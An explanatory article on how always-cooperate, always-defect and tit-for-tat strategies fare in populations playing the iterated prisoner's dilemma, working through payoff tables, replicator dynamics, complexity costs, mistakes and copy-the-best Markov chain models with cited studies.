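# Always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat: how the three strategies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma compete in populations of many players

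## What are the game, the three strategies and the population?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, yet two players who both cooperate earn more than two who both defect. Biologists, economists and political scientists use the game to study how cooperation can survive among self-interested individuals. They often model a population of many players, each with a fixed strategy, who occasionally switch to one that earns more. Three of the simplest strategies are always cooperate (ALLC), always defect (ALLD) and tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. These strategies make only nine pairings, so the payoffs can be worked out by hand, but it is harder to work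 out how the population changes once players start to switch.

### One round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, devised the game in early 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent means cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing means defecting.

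Each round has four possible payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation; two cooperators get R each, the reward; two defectors get P each, the punishment; and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The examples from here on use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, the values in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010). With these values, defecting earns more than cooperating against both a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0.1). Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

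Studies of the repeated game usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5.1. If T were 7, two players could take turns exploiting each other and average 3.55 a round, more than they would get from steady cooperation. None of the nine pairings involves turn-taking as long as everyone plays without error. The condition starts to matter when players make mistakes, because a single accidental defection between two TFT players makes them take turns exploiting each other.

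### Ten rounds, three strategies

When the game is repeated, a player's move can depend on what the other player did before. This also greatly increases the number of possible strategies. A strategy without randomness has to specify a move for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far. Over ten rounds there are 1,023 such sequences, and therefore 2 to the power 1,023 strategies. Nobody can analyse them all, so theorists pick a few. ALLC, ALLD and TFT are a common choice, and the 2025 article *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* still begins with them. They are a sensible choice because ALLC and ALLD cooperate or defect regardless of what the opponent does, while TFT responds to the opponent in about the simplest possible way.

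Suppose a TFT player meets an ALLD player in a match of m rounds, with m = 10 in the running example. In round 1 the TFT player cooperates and earns 0.1, while the ALLD player defects and earns 5. From round 2 on, the TFT player copies the ALLD player's defection, so both defect and earn 1 per round. After 10 rounds the TFT player has 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 and the ALLD player has 5 + 9 = 14. For any m, the totals are S + (m−1)P for the TFT player and T + (m−1)P for the ALLD player.

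The other pairings are easier, since each repeats one round m times. The entries below are the row player's total over a match.

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | mR | mS | mR |
| ALLD | mT | mP | T + (m−1)P |
| TFT | mR | S + (m−1)P | mR |

With the running example's numbers:

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 1 | 30 |
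| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 | 9.1 | 30 |

Some models, including the one Bladon and colleagues analyse, subtract a small complexity cost c from every payoff to TFT, because a TFT player has to remember the opponent's last move. The running example sets c to zero.

TFT never outscores its opponent in a match, whatever strategy the opponent plays. A TFT player defects exactly when its opponent defected in the previous round, so over the whole match the opponent defects either equally often or once more, with the extra defection in the last round. Each round in which only one player defects puts that player T − S ahead. The opponent therefore finishes either level with the TFT player or T − S ahead, however long the match. Here T − S is 4.9, the difference between the scores of 14 and 9.1.

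ALLC and TFT behave identically when no ALLD players are present. Every match is then ten rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 30 to each player, so a rule based only on payoffs cannot favor either strategy. Against an ALLD player, ALLC earns 1 and TFT earns 9.1. TFT therefore does at least as well as ALLC against all three strategies, but it has an advantage only while defectors remain.

ALLD is the strict best reply to itself. Over ten rounds against ALLD, ALLD earns 10, TFT earns 9.1 and ALLC earns 1. TFT earns P − S = 0.9 less than ALLD because it cooperates in the first round, and this gap is the same for any match length. When m is at least 3, TFT is also a best reply to itself, but not a strict one. Against TFT over ten rounds, TFT and ALLC both earn 30 and ALLD earns 14. With two rounds, ALLD and TFT would both earn 6.

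All of this depends on players having only three strategies. A player who knew that the match would end after round 10 could cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last, and score 32 against a TFT player instead of 30.

### Axelrod's tournaments

TFT cannot beat any opponent it plays, but it won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he collected programs mainly from game theorists and made each play all the others. Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, whose 62 entrants already knew the results of the first. Axelrod ranked programs by average score and gave no credit for beating an opponent, so steady mutual cooperation with many partners was worth more than narrow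 wins.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. TFT, the original winner, won 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate relative of TFT by Otto Borufsen won 31%. TFT's success depended on its opponents, and players in this tournament cooperated in 75% of moves. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, TFT fell out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies without these random changes, it did not make the top sixteen.

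In a tournament, the mix of strategies stays the same however well each one scores. Axelrod also tried letting the mix change, with each program's share of the next round depending on its score in the last. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), which Axelrod wrote with the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, then applied the approach to biology, where payoffs stand for reproductive success. When the mix changes in this way, the strategies left at the end can differ from the one that scored best against the original mix.

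### The population

Each of N players uses one of the three strategies. Every player plays an m-round match against every other player and adds up the payoffs. Some players then change strategy, and everyone plays again. The population is well mixed because every pair meets, so nobody has neighbours or favourite partners. If a players use ALLC, d use ALLD and t use TFT, a TFT player's total in the running example is 30a + 9.1d + 30(t−1), with t−1 because players do not play themselves. Some papers divide these totals by N−1 to get an average, which does not change how the players rank.

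The update rule determines how players switch strategies. In a deliberately crude example with five players, one of the lowest earners copies the highest earner after each round of matches. The population starts with one ALLC, two ALLD and two TFT players.

| ALLC, ALLD, TFT players | ALLC total | ALLD total | TFT total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 62 | 88 | 78.2 |
| 0, 3, 2 | – | 48 | 57.3 |
| 0, 2, 3 | – | 52 | 78.2 |
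| 0, 1, 4 | – | 56 | 99.1 |
| 0, 0, 5 | – | – | 120 |

The ALLD players lead at first, and the ALLC player switches to ALLD. With no ALLC player left to exploit, the defectors fall behind and switch to TFT one by one. If only the update rule changes, so that all five players copy the highest earner at once, everybody switches to ALLD after the first round of matches. The population then stays there permanently, with each player earning 40 instead of 120.

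When all five players use the same strategy, whether TFT, ALLD or ALLC, they have no other strategy to copy, so the population is in an absorbing state, which the update rule never leaves. Whether a mixture can be absorbing depends on the rule. For example, three TFT and two ALLC players earn 120 each, so if players copy only those who earn more, nobody ever switches strategy.

In most models, copying is partly random. In the version that Bladon and colleagues study, two players are picked at random, and the probability that one copies the other's strategy depends on payoffs. The selection strength w, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much payoffs matter. A player's reproductive fitness is 1 − w plus w times the average payoff per match. In the starting population above, the ALLD players average 22 a match and the ALLC player 15.5. With w = 1 the ALLD players have a 42% advantage in fitness,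 with w = 0.01 it is about 6%, and with w = 0 the game has no effect on fitness.

Under a rule like this the mixture of three TFT and two ALLC players does not stand still. Payoffs are equal, so neither strategy has an edge, but by luck a TFT player copies an ALLC player here and an ALLC player copies a TFT player there, and the numbers wander. This is neutral drift. In a finite population it ends only when one of the two strategies has disappeared. With chance in the copying the only absorbing states are the three uniform populations, and sooner or later the population reaches one of them. (In a very large population the luck averages out, and a deterministic formula, the replicator equation, describes the shares instead.)

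With a small probability u, the mutation rate, a player adopts a random strategy instead of copying another player. A lost strategy can therefore return, so no state is absorbing any more. How well an ALLD mutant does depends on how many of the other players have drifted from TFT to ALLC. Against four TFT players, the mutant earns 56 and each of them earns 99.1. If one of the four has drifted to ALLC, the mutant earns 92, still slightly less than the TFT players' 99.1. If two have, it earns 128 against their 99.1, and copying now favours defection. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) describes this as TFT's weakness. Defectors cannot invade a population of TFT players directly, but ALLC players can enter it without any advantage, and defectors can then follow.

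### Two meanings of "many players"

The game described so far has two players, however large the population. A thousand players form 499,500 pairs, each pair plays its own match, and a TFT player remembers and responds to each opponent separately. Many players can also take part in a single game. The usual example is the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. A defection there harms the whole group, and "repeat the other player's last move" has no clear meaning when two of the four other players defected. A group version of TFT therefore needs a rule for how many others must cooperate before it cooperates in return. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* covers both games, and in both TFT can keep non-cooperators out if the expected number of rounds is high enough.

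## What happens in a very large population without chance or mutation?

In a very large population, chance differences in who copies whom average out, so the starting mix of strategies determines how the population changes. Without mutation, a strategy that is absent at the start stays absent. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they make it possible to calculate exactly which starting mixes end in defection and how much protection TFT gives.

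### The replicator equation

Let a, d and t now stand for the shares of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players, so that a + d + t = 1. The replicator equation gives the speed at which each share changes. For TFT it reads:

rate of change of t = t × (TFT's payoff − the population's average payoff)

The equations for a and d have the same form. A strategy spreads if it earns more than average and declines if it earns less. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 (Hofbauer and Sigmund 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*).

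Copying between players leads to the same equation. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, suppose that each player occasionally compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and, if the other earns more, switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. TFT and ALLD players meet in proportion to t × d, so TFT's net gain from ALLD is t × d × (TFT's payoff − ALLD's payoff). Likewise, its net gain from ALLC is t × a × (TFT's payoff − ALLC's payoff). The two sum to t times the difference between TFT's payoff and the average payoff, which is the replicator equation.

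In the running example the average payoffs per match are:

- ALLC: 30 − 29d
- ALLD: 50a + 10d + 14t
- TFT: 30 − 20.9d

With a third of the population using each strategy, ALLC earns 20.3, ALLD 24.7 and TFT 23.0, and the average is 22.7. ALLD and TFT earn more than the average, so at first both spread at the expense of ALLC. ALLD earns the most by exploiting ALLC players, but those players become rarer, and the population ends with no defectors, 17% ALLC and 83% TFT.

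The equation depends only on differences in payoff, so adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes nothing. The selection strength w affects only the speed of change, which is slower when selection is weaker. A share can approach zero but never reach it, so "dies out" below means that a share shrinks towards zero for good.

### Two strategies at a time

Hofbauer and Sigmund list four possible outcomes when only two strategies are present. One strategy may always win, the two may settle into a stable mixture, either may win depending on their starting proportions, or, in a special case, every mixture stays as it is. The three pairings of ALLC, ALLD and TFT produce all of these except the stable mixture.

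In a population of only ALLC and ALLD players, ALLD always earns more. Its advantage is 20a + 9d per match, where a and d are the shares of ALLC and ALLD players, so it ranges from 9 when nearly everyone defects to 20 when nearly everyone cooperates. Even if only one player in a million defects at first, cooperation eventually disappears.

Between TFT and ALLD, the starting shares decide. A TFT player does worse than an ALLD player against an ALLD partner, by P − S = 0.9, and better against a TFT partner, by m(R−P) − (T−P) = 16. TFT's advantage therefore grows with the number of TFT players around to cooperate with. The two effects balance when TFT's share equals

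x* = (P−S) / (m(R−P) − T + 2P − S)

which is 0.9/16.9, or 5.3%, in the running example. If TFT starts at 5%, it earns 10.15 per match and ALLD earns 10.20, so TFT dies out. If it starts at 6%, it earns 10.35 against 10.24, and ALLD dies out. At exactly 5.3% the two would coexist, but any disturbance tips the population one way or the other.

Longer matches lower this threshold, because TFT's loss occurs only in the first round, while its gains from mutual cooperation grow with every round. The threshold x* is 31% with three rounds, 13% with five and 0.46% with 100. For long matches it is roughly 0.45/m, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the share TFT needs. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) gives the minimum length as (T−P)/(R−P) rounds, which is two here. With two rounds or fewer, TFT cannot displace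 ALLD from any starting share.

In an infinite population, a single TFT player's share is zero, which is below x* however small x* becomes. Under the replicator equation, a lone TFT player therefore cannot invade a population of defectors. In a finite population, one player out of a hundred is already 1%, and chance can raise TFT's share above x*.

ALLC and TFT earn the same when no defectors are present, so every mixture of the two is a resting point. A population of 90% TFT and 10% ALLC stays that way, and so does one with the proportions reversed. But the two populations react very differently when defectors appear.

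### When defectors enter a cooperating population

Suppose a few ALLD players appear in a mixture of ALLC and TFT, where a is the fraction of ALLC players. Each ALLD player earns 50 from an ALLC partner and 14 from a TFT partner, or 14 + 36a on average, while everyone else earns 30. ALLD grows only if a is greater than 16/36, or about 44%. Below that limit, the defectors meet too many TFT players and die out immediately.

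Above 44%, defectors spread but do not necessarily take over. As long as any ALLD players are present, TFT earns 8.1d more than ALLC, because TFT avoids exploitation after the first round, so the ratio of TFT to ALLC players keeps rising. The defectors use up the ALLC players they exploit, and if enough TFT players are left when ALLC players run short, the defectors collapse. Brandt and Sigmund call this "a kind of Pyrrhic victory".

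The table shows what happens in the running example after a trace of ALLD enters different mixtures.

| Before: ALLC / TFT | Highest ALLD share | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% | no growth | 40% ALLC, 60% TFT |
| 50% / 50% | 3% | 38% ALLC, 62% TFT |
| 70% / 30% | 53% | 11% ALLC, 89% TFT |
| 85% / 15% | 90% | almost all TFT |
| 90% / 10% | 100% | all ALLD |

In the third row, TFT's share first dips from 30% to 27%, because ALLD is growing at the expense of both other strategies, and then climbs to 89%. After this burst of defection, the population has far less ALLC than the 44% that defectors need to invade, so a second invasion fails at once. In the fourth row, nine in ten players are defecting at the worst point, and cooperation still recovers completely. If ALLC's initial share is five percentage points higher, cooperation never recovers.

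The boundary between these fates has a simple form. ALLD takes over if

(T−R)a + (P−S)d > [m(R−P) − (T−P)]t

and dies out if the inequality runs the other way. With the running example's numbers this is 2a + 0.9d > 16t. When there are no ALLC players it gives the 5.3% threshold again. When there are almost no ALLD players it says that TFT must make up more than one ninth of the population, or 11.1%. This holds because the quantity a^(1/9) × t^(−10/9) × (16t − 2a − 0.9d) stays constant along every path the population can take, so its sign never changes. The figures in the table follow from the same quantity: its value just before the burst must equal its value just after.

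Brandt and Sigmund found a conserved quantity of this kind in a version of the game where cooperating means paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. In that version T−R equals P−S, so the boundary is a fixed share of TFT, whatever the proportions of the other two. In the running example, defecting gains more against a cooperator (T−R = 2) than against a defector (P−S = 0.9), so TFT needs a larger share when the rest are mostly ALLC. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies different strategies, for which the boundary changes from straight to curved as T + P passes 2R.

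If every possible starting mix of the three strategies were equally likely, about 16% would end in defection with ten-round matches. The number of rounds matters a great deal here, but much less for the 44% limit:

| Rounds (m) | ALLD can start to spread if ALLC exceeds | ALLD then takes over if TFT is below | Starting mixes that end in ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 66% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 25% | 35% |
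| 10 | 44.4% | 11.1% | 16% |
| 20 | 47.4% | 5.3% | 8% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The second column never rises above (R−P)/(T−P), which is 50%, however long the matches are. An ALLD player scores 5 instead of 3 in every round against an ALLC player, so longer matches increase the gains from exploitation as well as the losses against TFT. When more than half the players are ALLC, outbreaks of defection still occur, but long matches make them very likely to die out.

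ALLD can invade a TFT population once ALLC has become common in it, which García and van Veelen (2018) call an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The replicator equation cannot make ALLC common in this way, because the shares of TFT and ALLC stay fixed when there are no defectors. In a real population, chance would change those shares.

Brandt and Sigmund add random shocks and find, oddly, that cooperators are safer when defectors invade often. Each failed invasion raises TFT's share relative to ALLC, which keeps the population resistant. If invasions are rare, the mixture has time to drift to the end of the line where too few TFT players are left to resist one. The argument depends on mutation being too rare to push the mixture steadily in one direction, and on the population being large enough for TFT to survive the worst of a burst. In the 85%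 case, ALLC and TFT together make up only a tenth of the players at the peak of the burst, so TFT could die out if the population were too small.

### Matches that never end

Toupo and colleagues study the limit of this process, in which two players who meet play forever and care only about their average payoff per round. They use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A TFT player loses the first round against an ALLD player, but one round out of infinitely many doesn't affect the average, so both earn 1.

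This removes ALLD's only advantage over TFT. The two strategies now earn the same against an ALLD partner, while against a TFT partner TFT earns 3 and ALLD earns 1. In a population of just these two strategies, TFT's average payoff exceeds ALLD's by twice TFT's share of the population, so the threshold x* has fallen to zero. A population of only ALLD players is still a resting point, but it is no longer stable, because any amount of TFT, however small, will grow.

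Nearly every starting mix then ends in full cooperation, with the final proportions of TFT and ALLC depending on the starting mix. The exceptions are populations with no TFT, where ALLD beats ALLC. When TFT is present, ALLD can still spread temporarily, because it earns more than the others when ALLC makes up over half of an otherwise cooperating population, but it always dies out.

This is about the best result for cooperation in this model, and it depends on two ties. ALLD and TFT earn the same payoff against ALLD because the payoffs leave out the first round, and ALLC and TFT earn the same payoff whenever defectors are absent. Very small changes to the payoffs break both ties.

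### A small cost for TFT

Toupo and colleagues next subtract the complexity cost c from TFT's payoff in every round. Without defectors, ALLC now earns 3 and TFT earns 3 − c. Only the two ends of the line of resting points remain at rest. Between them, the population moves slowly but steadily from TFT to ALLC, so a pure TFT population that gains a few ALLC players moves towards unconditional cooperation even without chance.

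TFT earns d − c more than ALLC per round, where d is ALLD's share of the population and c is the payoff TFT loses each round by having to remember. With c = 0.05, TFT gains on ALLC only while ALLD makes up more than 5% of the population, and below that ALLC gains on TFT. TFT can also no longer invade a population of defectors from an arbitrarily small share, because it earns 1 − c per round there and ALLD earns 1. With c = 0.05, it needs a starting share above 2.5%.

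All three strategies earn the same in only one mixture, which for c = 0.05 is 5% ALLD, 48.75% TFT and 46.25% ALLC. A population slightly off this mixture circles around it. ALLC rises while defectors are scarce, ALLD rises when ALLC is common, TFT rises in response to ALLD, and ALLD falls again. The circles get wider each time. Brandt and Sigmund find the same unstable balance point in matches of limited length. In the running example, with a cost of 0.1 per match, it is at 1.2% ALLD, 55.2% TFT and 43.6% ALLC.

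Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that the widening cannot settle into a regular rhythm because, with three strategies, the replicator equation has no isolated cycle that neighbouring paths approach. Eventually a burst of defection begins when too little TFT is left to stop it, and ALLD takes over. Toupo and colleagues find that ALLD takes over in the long run whatever the cost c, although the paths to that outcome differ for small and large c.

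The size of c affects how long cooperation lasts. Without defectors, the odds of ALLC against TFT grow at a rate proportional to c, so halving c doubles the time ALLC needs to go from 1% of the population to 50%. Defectors in an all-ALLC population, by contrast, have an advantage of T − R = 2 per round. With c = 0.05, that is 40 times ALLC's advantage over TFT, so cooperation can appear stable for a very long time and then collapse quickly.

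In the replicator equation, TFT fails if playing it reduces a player's payoff even slightly. Like the more optimistic conclusion it replaces, this one is fragile. The collapse is permanent only because nothing brings TFT back once it has gone, and a little steady mutation can instead keep the population cycling with substantial cooperation.

### A symmetry between cooperators and defectors

The other tie, between ALLC and TFT, also breaks when players make mistakes. *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (Baek, Yi and Jeong, 2017) studies endless matches in which each player makes the wrong move with a small probability e. A cooperator pays a cost and the other player receives a larger benefit. TFT has no complexity cost.

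Mistakes hurt TFT most when it plays itself. After one mistake, two TFT players take turns exploiting each other until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over an endless match they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so their average payoff is only half that of steady cooperation, however rare the mistakes are. ALLC keeps cooperating after a mistake, so it does better than TFT in a population of TFT players. ALLD still beats ALLC, and TFT beats ALLD once TFT is common enough, so the three strategies now form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

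Baek and colleagues show that this loop has a symmetry. If you take any path the population can follow, swap the shares of ALLC and ALLD, and run it backwards in time, you get another path that the same equation allows. To prove it, they show that the growth rate of ALLC in any mix and the growth rate of ALLD in the mix with those two shares swapped add up to zero.

Every resting point must have a mirror image in which the ALLC and ALLD shares trade places, and if one attracts nearby paths, the other must repel them. Only one resting point contains all three strategies, so it must be its own mirror image. ALLC and ALLD therefore have equal shares there, and the point can neither attract nor repel all nearby paths. The population circles around it without spiralling in or out.

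When mistakes are rare, TFT's share at this point is close to the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit, and ALLC and ALLD split the rest equally. If the cost is half the benefit, the point is about 50% TFT, 25% ALLC and 25% ALLD. ALLD earns more than ALLC when the two play each other, but TFT players offset this advantage by withholding cooperation from defectors.

The researchers checked this numerically with e = 0.01, starting from every mix of the three strategies in steps of a tenth. For cost-to-benefit ratios up to about 0.8, the long-run average matched the balance point from every start. Above 0.8, some starts ended with only ALLD left. A small region near pure ALLD also leads to defection at lower ratios, but it was too small to show up on a grid of tenths.

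The symmetry depends on players making mistakes and on the replicator equation, so it doesn't make cooperation and defection equal in general. Without mistakes, every mixture of ALLC and TFT stays constant, but most mixtures of ALLD and TFT change. Baek and colleagues also found the symmetry when they replaced TFT with a strategy that does the opposite of the other player's last move. It disappeared when they ran the same three strategies in a finite population, where one player at a time reproduces and another dies.

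## Where does a population end if everyone copies the best performer?

The replicator equation applies to populations so large that chance effects average out. In a group of 15 players chance matters, but the group has only 136 possible states, one for each way to divide the players among three strategies. For a given update rule, a short program can compute the probability of moving from each state to every other. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (Kehagias, 2025) analyzes the contest between ALLC, ALLD and TFT this way for populations of 3 to 60 players. The Matlab code is publicly available as the *Evolutionary Games Toolkit* (Kehagias, 2025).

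### The rule and its three end states

The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and each match lasts 1,000 rounds. A match earns the row player:

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| ALLD | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,002 |
| TFT | 3,000 | 1,999 | 3,000 |

In matches this long, TFT's loss in the first round hardly counts.

Everyone plays everyone else and adds up their payoffs. Then one player, chosen at random, copies the strategy of whoever earned the most. If two strategies tie for the highest total, the player picks one of them with equal chance. A player who already uses the top strategy keeps it. Each revision is one step, and everyone plays again before the next.

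With three players, one of each type, ALLD earns 6,002, TFT 4,999 and ALLC 4,000. Whichever of the other two revises first copies ALLD, and the last player then does the same, so the population always ends at ALLD. With two TFT players and one ALLD player, the TFT players earn 4,999 each and the ALLD player earns 4,004, so the ALLD player switches to TFT.

The three uniform populations are again absorbing states, and under this rule there are no others. Kehagias correctly concludes that every population reaches one of the three with probability one, though some take an extremely long time.

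### Who earns the most

Let a, d and t again be the numbers of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players, with at least one ALLD player present. A TFT player earns 999 more than an ALLC player for each ALLD player in the population, so the top earner is always an ALLD or a TFT player.

To see which, compare one player of each kind. They face the same opponents, apart from each other. Against each of the a ALLC players, ALLD earns 1,000 more. Against each of the other t − 1 TFT players, TFT earns 998 more. Against each of the other defectors ALLD is a single point ahead, and in their own match it is 3 points ahead. The TFT player's lead over the ALLD player therefore comes to

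1,000 × (t − a − 1) − d − 2t

The terms after the bracket come from first rounds. They add up to less than 2N, so they cannot outweigh a difference of 1,000 unless the population has more than 500 players. When t = a + 1, the bracket is zero and these terms put ALLD ahead. So ALLD is the top strategy when t is at most a + 1, and TFT is when t is at least a + 2. Kehagias states the same condition for any match with more than 2N rounds, but leaves the proof to a later publication.

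The outcome depends on whether TFT players outnumber the ALLC players, whom ALLD can exploit, and hardly at all on the number of defectors. Once TFT players outnumber ALLC players, they always will, because every player who changes strategy switches to TFT and the number of ALLC players can only fall. The defectors are then certain to disappear.

According to Kehagias's second proposition, a population that starts with 2a + d < N + 1 is sure to end in ALLC or TFT. This cannot be right as printed, because a population of only defectors has 2a + d = N and would qualify. So would 15 players with five of each strategy, a population Kehagias describes as about equally likely to end in TFT or ALLD. The bound N − 1 works, because 2a + d < N − 1 is equivalent to t ≥ a + 2.

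### The chance of escaping universal defection

When ALLD leads, the population can still avoid universal defection. Each revision turns an ALLC or TFT player into a defector, or changes nothing if the player already defects. If enough ALLC players happen to convert early, the remaining TFT players outnumber the ALLC players by two, and TFT takes the lead. Kehagias gives no formula for the probability of this, but the rule is simple enough to derive one.

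In a population of one ALLC player, two TFT players and some defectors, ALLD leads because TFT players outnumber ALLC players by only one. The three non-defectors are equally likely to be the first to revise, and whoever does so switches to ALLD. If the ALLC player goes first, the two remaining TFT players take the lead and cooperation wins. If a TFT player goes first, one ALLC player and one TFT player remain, and ALLD cannot lose. Cooperation therefore has a one in three chance of winning.

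Choosing the reviser at random changes the outcome of the five-player example from the opening section, which had one ALLC, two ALLD and two TFT players. There the lowest earner always revised first, so the ALLC player switched strategy before the TFT players did, and TFT took over every time. With a random reviser, TFT takes over one time in three, including at the payoffs used in that example.

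In the general case, the a + t non-defectors convert in random order. If we reverse the process and add the players back one at a time, starting with the last to convert, TFT's lead over ALLC starts at 0, rises or falls by 1 with each player, and ends at t − a. Escape happens if the lead reaches 2 at any point.

The reflection argument, a standard trick for random walks, counts the orders that do this. Take an order in which the lead reaches 2, and from that moment on swap every TFT player for an ALLC player and the reverse. The altered order has a + 2 TFT players and t − 2 ALLC players. As long as t is at most a + 2, every order with those numbers arises in this way exactly once. Dividing the number of such orders by the number of all orders gives

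chance of escape = t(t − 1) / ((a + 1)(a + 2))

for t up to a + 2, where it reaches 1. It stays at 1 for larger t. With one ALLC and two TFT players it gives 2/6, as above. With five of each strategy it gives 20/42, or 48%, which agrees with Kehagias's "about equal".

The number of defectors does not appear in the formula, provided there is at least one. Extra defectors slow the process down, because more revisions change nothing, but they do not alter who wins. Population size does matter. If a population starts with equal numbers of the three strategies, its chance of escape is:

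| Players of each strategy | Population | Ends without defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 12 | 40% |
| 5 | 15 | 48% |
| 10 | 30 | 68% |
| 20 | 60 | 82% |

Tit-for-tat needs a lead of only two players, whatever the population size, and a longer shuffle is more likely to produce that lead at some point.

If TFT starts well behind ALLC, a larger population helps less. As the population grows, the chance of escape approaches the square of t/a, so with half as many TFT players as ALLC players it approaches but never exceeds 25%. In such a population, ALLC and TFT players disappear at the same rate per head, so the ratio between them barely changes until very few are left. Escape then depends on which strategies those last few use. If the final two non-defectors both use TFT, they earn 3,000 from each other and lose only a point or so against each defector, which makes them the top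 earners even against 995 defectors.

If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, the chance that a population ends without defectors is 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 61%. TFT outnumbers ALLC in half of the starting mixes, and those all end in cooperation. In the other half, the average chance of ending without defectors is about 23%. In a population of 15, the overall chance is 49%, counting only mixes that start with at least one defector.

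The 61% holds only if each match has more than twice as many rounds as the population has players. If the population is far larger than the number of rounds, two surviving TFT players can no longer outscore the defectors, so the late escapes no longer happen and slightly under half of all starts end in cooperation.

### The same game under two update rules

If everyone copies the best performer, ALLD takes over from between 39% and 50% of starting mixes. Under the replicator equation with the same payoffs, the boundary formula in the previous section shows that ALLD takes over only if TFT starts below one part in 999, which happens in about 0.2% of starting mixes.

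A population of 15 players, five of each strategy, shows why copying the best performer gives a different result from the replicator equation. An ALLD player earns 38,010, a TFT player 36,995 and an ALLC player 32,000. TFT is less than 3% behind ALLD and above the average of 35,668, so it would spread under the replicator equation. Players who copy only the top earner ignore how close TFT came, so TFT and ALLC players switch to ALLD at the same rate per head. Under the replicator equation, ALLC disappears first, and the defectors are then left with opponents who do not cooperate with them.

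Longer matches make little difference under copy-the-best. In a population of 60, going from 1,000 rounds to a million does not save any additional starting mix from ALLD, because the ranking of the three strategies is already fixed. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the share of starting mixes that ALLD wins shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), differences between update rules may not matter in a well-mixed population, since they do not generally change the outcome. This holds for the two rules compared here when the population contains only ALLC and ALLD, because ALLD wins under both. Once TFT is added, the two rules can lead to different outcomes.

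### A higher reward for cooperation

Kehagias also varied R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, in a population of 30 while keeping the other payoffs fixed. As R rose from 3.0 to 3.8, fewer and fewer starting states led to ALLD.

An ALLD player earns T − R more per round than a TFT player when the partner is ALLC, but R − P less when the partner is TFT. Apart from the small first-round terms, TFT outscores ALLD when (R − P)(t − 1) is greater than (T − R)a, where a and t are the numbers of ALLC and TFT players. Raising R helps TFT by making it less profitable to exploit ALLC and more profitable to cooperate with TFT.

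| R | TFT players needed to lead if ten use ALLC | Starting mixes in which TFT leads at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 12 | 50% |
| 3.2 | 8 | 60% |
| 3.5 | 5 | 75% |
| 3.8 | 3 | 90% |

The last column, for a large population in still longer matches, equals (R − P)/(T − P). This is also the highest share of ALLC that a cooperating population can contain without letting defectors spread, as described in the previous section. At R = 3.8, a population with ten ALLC players and three TFT players is certain to drive out its 17 defectors. At R = 3.0, its chance of doing so is 6/132, or about 5%.

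### After the last defector

A population that doesn't end up all ALLD usually goes straight to all TFT, because revising players all copy TFT until no defectors remain. Sometimes a few ALLC players are left when the last defector switches. When the population starts with five players of each strategy, this happens in 9.5% of cases. In another 38% the population becomes all TFT, and in 52% it becomes all ALLD.

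With no defectors left, ALLC and TFT players all earn the same, so both strategies count as best. The reviser then picks ALLC or TFT with equal chance, however common each one is. Suppose 14 players use TFT and one uses ALLC. The next step turns a TFT player into an ALLC player with probability 47%, and the lone ALLC player into a TFT player with probability 3%. When TFT is rare, the probabilities are reversed. The population therefore keeps returning to an even mix, although neither strategy earns more.

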